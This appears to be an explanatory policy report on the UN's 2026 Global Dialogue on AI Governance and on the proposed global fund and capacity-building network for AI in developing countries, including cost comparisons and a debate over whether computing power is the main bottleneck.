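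Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion of the organisation among AI policy specialists. They noted that no Western country and few African countries had joined, and some thought it was more about appearances than firm commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The weak African support is the most revealing point, because an offer of AI capacity should be most attractive in Africa. Still, 29 signatures are a reasonable start for a new body, and its founding members may agree more easily than 193 governments do.

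The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence" of the United States, but also call it outside or peripheral to the process. "Peripheral" is fairer, since an American official did speak, though she was far junior to the ministers many other countries sent.

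The United States put more effort into its own coalition. In late June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at the summit, ten days before its ambassador opened the Dialogue. Small countries evidently don't feel they have to choose between an American coalition and the UN.

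The American government also pays attention to frontier AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Although it is mainly about security, it fits badly with the White House science director's earlier dismissal of existential risk. The United States therefore seems to object more to handling dangerous models through the UN than to the work itself.

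Several of the specialists feared that the two coalitions would push countries to see AI governance as a contest between blocs. If that happens, the Dialogue could become more valuable as the one place where both sides meet, but agreement there could also become harder to reach.

### Companies and civil society

In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business groups asked governments to close gaps in infrastructure and skills and to widen access to computing power and data. These requests overlap with what the G77 wanted. A new data centre in Nairobi, for example, serves Kenya's development plans and also creates customers for the company that supplies the chips.

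Aneja and Gupta distrust this overlap. They accuse the UN of assuming that more access to AI is always desirable, which leaves little room to ask who profits or whether the technology works in a particular project. They point out that opportunities and capacity came before safety and human rights in the order of themes. Their criticism is useful but can go too far, because governments in poor countries themselves asked for capacity, and the G77 wanted to be able to govern and adapt AI as well as buy it. A regulator that can test a diagnostic tool, for example, is better able to reject a bad one.

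The largest AI companies could exert more influence elsewhere than at a two-day meeting with thousands of participants. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June. The ITU's new AI for Good commission, which includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July.

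The *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, sets out what five civil society coalitions wanted from the co-chairs. The coalitions asked for a "precautionary approach" to become the baseline for developing and using AI, and for bans or moratoria on the worst uses. These included mass surveillance with biometric data, social scoring, AI systems that use lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

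That list covers both present harms and catastrophic risk, and the coalitions justified all of it through human rights law. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a follow-up meeting on 8 July, where participants also wanted developers to have duties on "controllability". In a session on red lines, they urged policymakers not to wait for scientific consensus before acting on harms that rights groups had already documented. People worried about loss of control also argue for acting on that risk before scientists agree. The supposed rivalry between the two camps was much less visible in Geneva than in the dispute over extinction talk in 2023 and 2024.

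Of these civil society requests, only the broadest, a general commitment to human rights, appears among the four areas of convergence. Governments kept out the requests that would have constrained them.

### Whether talking is enough

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with including people whom earlier meetings had ignored. They mainly object that another place to discuss AI harms adds little, because researchers and affected communities have been documenting many of them for years. The UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also say that speakers seldom identified who was responsible for the harms, whether frontier companies or governments, and largely left out war and domestic surveillance. The Dialogue's mandate excludes war but not domestic surveillance, so governments had no procedural excuse for avoiding the latter.

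The schedule strengthens the complaint, because the next session is ten months after Geneva. If the trend the Panel cited continues, the best systems will by then handle software tasks roughly three to six times as long. A forum that meets once a year and makes no decisions will struggle to keep its agenda current, let alone its conclusions.

Supporters reply that governments can't agree on rules for the world while most of the world is excluded from the talks. López told reporters that many countries had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, told the meeting that talks on AI are legitimate only if the global South can take part substantively and with an equal voice. Several of the specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from thought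 Geneva was the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. The specialists' overall verdict was "glass-half-full", though some found the discussion abstract.

The consultations provide a rough test of this reply. Governments ranked capacity first, and it dominates the co-chairs' list. Safety, which most other groups ranked first, has no point of its own on that list. Inclusion therefore gave previously absent governments much more influence than it gave the organisations that came with them. At the 8 July meeting, participants complained that nobody could see how their contributions affected the outcome, and the Global Network Initiative described a gap between "symbolic inclusion" and "actual agency".

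Even the strongest advocates of inclusion want more than talk. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre demanded "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". Its seven priorities included treating national training data as a sovereign resource, mandatory technology transfer, and a role for developing countries in setting safety standards and tests. It said that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". Inclusion is a good defence of a first meeting, but it would sound like an excuse by the third or fourth.

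Smaller groups of countries could also act without waiting for everyone. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from a German political foundation, describes an event that took the campaign against landmines as a model, because small and medium-sized states worked with civil society to achieve a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, yet it still reduced the use of mines. Frontier AI would be harder to regulate this way, because a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the developers.

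Buyers still have some leverage. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue help governments with purchasing standards, disclosure rules and systems for reporting incidents. For instance, forty health ministries could agree to buy only AI tools that have passed safety tests in their patients' languages. A supplier would lose more business by ignoring forty ministries than by ignoring one. Such an agreement would not need a treaty or an American vote, though it would do more to help patients than to address concerns about unreleased frontier models.

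### From Geneva to New York

The Summary appeared two months after the meeting, while leading researchers and technology executives were publicly arguing about whether to slow AI development. AI then came up throughout the General Assembly's high-level week in September and in the Security Council, as the title of the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) indicates. The specialists at the Brookings discussion in July had doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open models.

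On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will lead the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN has scheduled it back to back with a forum on technology for the SDGs, again linking the Dialogue to development. But South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit where ministers discussed dangerous capabilities in frontier models, so Cha's government knows that subject well.

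The new co-chairs have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who could simply report what they had heard. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Williams and Cha must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities. The results will inform the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue. Civil society groups want the co-chairs to consult them before then at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. A network of researchers from developing countries is preparing its own AI safety report for a summit that Switzerland will host in 2027.

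A new Secretary-General will also be in office by May. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice critical for the UN's work on AI, and Guterres's speech illustrates why. He could not bind anyone, but he put frontier systems on the agenda of a meeting where governments mostly wanted to talk about capacity. He told delegates he hoped they could say in New York that their work was making AI safer and fairer, and his successor will decide how hard to press them on that.

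## Money and capacity-building for developing countries

Developing countries got their priorities into almost every UN text on AI after 2023, but little money has followed. By early December 2026, no government or company was publicly known to have paid into, or pledged a sum to, the global fund the Advisory Body proposed in 2024. The capacity network has got further, with more than 20 countries offering centres for it. The Panel and the Dialogue exist, but governments gave neither its own budget.

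### What the fund would buy

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought many countries would never get the computing power, data and training they needed without outside help. It argued for that help partly on grounds of fairness, but it also expected richer countries to gain. Researchers from rival states who shared computers would get used to working together, and governments that drew on the same fund would have a reason to agree on common rules for data and models.

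The experts imagined a shared cluster where developers could train small and medium-sized models, or adapt open models with local data. Users would book time and pay a fee towards the cluster's upkeep. The fund would also pay people to assemble data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build. It would supply tools for testing security and safety, so a start-up with five employees could run standard tests instead of designing its own.

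They did not promise computing power "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and wrote that more of it might not always be the answer. The "floor" in their slogan meant a minimum level of capacity for every country.

Even modest AI projects can be expensive. The experts knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model. They thought the company would have spent a small fraction of that if it had owned the chips instead of renting them from a cloud provider.

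### From a price range to a target

In July 2025, Guterres answered governments' request for financing options with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, very few experts and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries build the leading models. The proposed fund would focus on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where a university or ministry has some basic computers and a small group of specialists is trying out AI in schools, clinics or farming.

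Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could build AI capacity in a first group of countries over two to four years. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he set a target of $3 billion. UN News reported that he described this as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, a comparison that holds only for companies with revenue above $300 billion. Spread over three years, the target comes to $1 billion a year, the top of the Advisory Body's estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year.

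Guterres's ideas for raising the money are inventive but not very convincing. One was for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Reaching his $3 billion target would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. As a model, he pointed to a successful charge on airline tickets that pays for global health programmes through the agency Unitaid. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, which is still less in total than his target.

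He also suggested bonds like those that pay for vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against the pledges so the money is available at once. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. But bonds only bring forward money that governments have already pledged, and so far they have not pledged any. The method also suits vaccines better than computers, since donors could still be paying in the 2040s for chips that went out of date before 2035.

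Governments have responded mostly with encouragement. In Geneva, the G77 asked for voluntary financing. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to establish the proposed fund. According to CADE, the Dialogue's co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing, data, skills and institutions. In its comments on the Advisory Body's interim report, the United States had called any new fund premature.

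Potential donors can also point to other schemes. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment programme. Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify their source of funding. He calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing. Private lenders are unlikely to fill the gap, because they expect low returns in the countries that need the most help.

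In July 2026, a year after his first proposal, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). The fund does not yet have a donor, and it will lose its most prominent advocate when he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026, for the departure date).

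### The fund beside the industry's spending

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, an average of $154 billion each. Much of the money would go to data centres. The table compares these sums with the full $3 billion target.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Result |
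|---|---|---|
| All five companies' investment in 2026 | $3 billion ÷ $770 billion | 0.4%, or about 34 hours of spending |
| The average company's investment in 2026 | $3 billion ÷ $154 billion | 1.9%, or about a week of spending |
| An equal share for each of the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable | $3 billion ÷ 92 | About $33 million |
| That share beside the $70 million training run | $33 million ÷ $70 million | 47% of one run |

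The companies build things other than AI infrastructure, so the first two rows slightly understate the fund's relative size. The fund would also start with a smaller group of countries, which would each get more than $33 million. Even with both adjustments, a single large company could pay for the whole fund with about a week's investment, and the fund could not make any recipient a serious competitor to that company.

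In a poor country, $33 million could still pay for several years of training, a useful collection of data in local languages and a good deal of rented computing. Comparisons with the technology industry show that rich companies and governments can afford the fund, but whether it would spend the money well depends on the projects it chooses.

Guterres wanted independent specialists to assess projects, and the AI fund to publish its contributions and decisions. Countries could receive money in stages as they met agreed goals, as they do from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. He also suggested that the AI fund close once it had met its own goals.

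### Centres without a fund

The Advisory Body designed the fund to send money through the capacity network's centres. It compared the network to a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, spread over many countries. The network would offer fellowships at universities and companies, and places where developers could safely test a system before using it on the public.

In 2025 Guterres invited governments to offer centres for a UN-supported network. By February 2026 he was "pleased" with their response, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). In July he said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the network, which the UN now calls the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The Advisory Body had hoped for at least one or two centres in every region, and there are enough nominations to meet that goal if the centres are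 well spread.

The network moved faster than the fund, probably because a government can nominate an institute it already pays for, keep control of it and earn some goodwill without giving money to the UN. But a nomination doesn't specify how many hours of computing a researcher in Malawi can book, or who will pay for her flight. Without the fund, the network also depends on what each host can spare, which is least in the countries that most need a centre. A better test of progress would be the number of people trained and hours of computing lent, especially to users from other countries.

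The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies led the work on financing. It does much of what the Advisory Body had planned for a separate AI office. The Advisory Body wanted that separate office to publish a yearly list of investment priorities, report to governments every three months and have the fund's first projects financed within six months of the fund's creation.

The UN has measured progress less strictly. Its web page *Objective 5.9*, which tracks this part of the Compact, lists the submission of the Secretary-General's report on financing options as the first milestone and marks it "Completed". This is accurate, since governments had asked only for options, but the report has not given anyone in a tier 0 country any computing power.

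### Who pays for the Panel and the Dialogue

Governments told the UN to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources and allowed donors to contribute more. The UN has been short of cash for several years, partly because some members, including the United States, pay their dues late or not in full. New work therefore competes with existing work for staff and money.

The Panel costs little by UN standards. Its members are unpaid and meet mostly online. The secretariat included its coordinator, Amandeep Gill, and eight people from his office: three for coordination, three for communications and two for fundraising and logistics.

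Even so, the UN's existing resources were not enough for the Panel's work. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, without which, it wrote, the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The secretariat did not publish the amounts. Spain's contribution may have included the members' meeting in Madrid.

The Panel had four donors by July 2026, compared with the Advisory Body's 14, and three of the four had also supported the Advisory Body. Having fewer donors makes the Panel more vulnerable if one loses interest. A government that dislikes a report can't veto it but can decline to fund the next one. All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, though there is no evidence that any of them has tried to influence its findings.

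Less money for travel would probably hurt Panel members from poorer countries most, because their universities are less able to cover the cost. A staff shortage could also slow the Panel's thematic briefs, its main way of keeping up with AI between annual reports.

The Dialogue depends on the same combination of existing resources and donations. Holding its short yearly session alongside other UN meetings saves money on venues and flights, but the session leaves little time to match countries that need help with those that offer it. Guterres had proposed a separate platform for this matching, where donors would meet every three months to compare plans and avoid funding the same project twice.

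### Whether computing is the bottleneck

Unequal access to computing power is the easiest part of the AI divide to measure and one of the most expensive to fix. Some of the Panel's evidence suggests that addressing it first may be a mistake.

The Panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, when people make it part of their daily work, and diffusion, when it spreads to other organisations and places. It wrote that access "does not by itself generate economic value". If a country receives free use of a model that reads chest X-rays, its hospitals have access immediately, but patients gain nothing until staff learn to use the model, doctors decide when to trust it and someone can treat the people it identifies. Adoption can fail because the initial costs are high, managers can't find a good use or employees don't want to change how they work.

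Organisations also had to adapt to earlier technologies before they saw clear gains. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly made them more productive, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Computers brought few visible gains until companies had retrained their workers and reorganised their data. Schools may now be at a similar stage with AI. About a third of teachers used it in 2024, and those who did not most often gave a lack of knowledge and skills as the reason.

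Supporters of this view would fund people, data and institutions first. The Panel's November finding that data is underfunded supports them, but the evidence for training programmes is weak. Guterres reported that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German training course for officials had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. He gave no figure for similar officials who had not taken the course, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

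The opposite argument is that skills and data are of limited use without computing power. A university can teach students to adapt a language model, but if they have nothing to run it on, the best of them will leave for a country where they can run one. A ministry that has collected thousands of hours of speech in a local language still needs computing power to build a working system and test whether it is safe.

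Experts who knew poorer countries well gave some support to both sides in the Advisory Body's opportunity scan. About 70 of them rated 13 barriers to using AI for economic activity and the SDGs from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Barrier in poorer countries | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Poor technological and communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to computing power | 4.44 |
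| Less ability to train people to build models | 4.38 |
| Trained people leaving the country | 4.37 |
| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance and standards | 3.71 |

Computing had the second-highest rating, but the top four ratings are within 0.1 points of one another, too close to identify a single bottleneck. International governance, the UN's speciality, had the lowest rating.

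The answer also depends on the country. Guterres recommended that countries in the lowest two tiers start with a small amount of local computing and rent the rest through the cloud, since they would struggle to keep a large cluster running or in use. Countries further along could move towards their own machines. This seems right on cost, but *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the T7 network of think tanks, which advises the G7, points out that a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access to rented computing.

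Shared regional computing clusters are a possible compromise. Participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados proposed them on 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Under the proposal, governments, businesses and philanthropies would give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The same participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, so they evidently thought that helping poorer countries and making the most dangerous systems safe could happen at the same time.

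A rough calculation shows the advantage of pooling. If a GPU costs $50,000 once installed and the fund spends $1 billion of its $3 billion on hardware, it could buy 20,000 GPUs, or about 217 for each of the 92 vulnerable countries. A team with a job that needs 1,000 GPUs for three weeks would need about 14 weeks on its country's 217. If the same 20,000 GPUs were in five regional pools of 4,000, the team could finish in three weeks and then free the machines for others. Even the pooled supply would be modest, since India alone plans to provide over 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

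Countries that pool infrastructure depend on a neighbour instead of a foreign company, and that neighbour could favour its own researchers or cut off a rival. T7 recommends joint control of shared infrastructure, binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service. It also prefers small, efficient models, which need fewer machines.

The case against starting with computing is therefore strong for a country with unreliable electricity and no one to maintain a cluster, but much weaker for a university that has trained researchers and good local data and must send its students abroad for computing time. If it had the money, a fund could pay for training in the country and computing time at the university.
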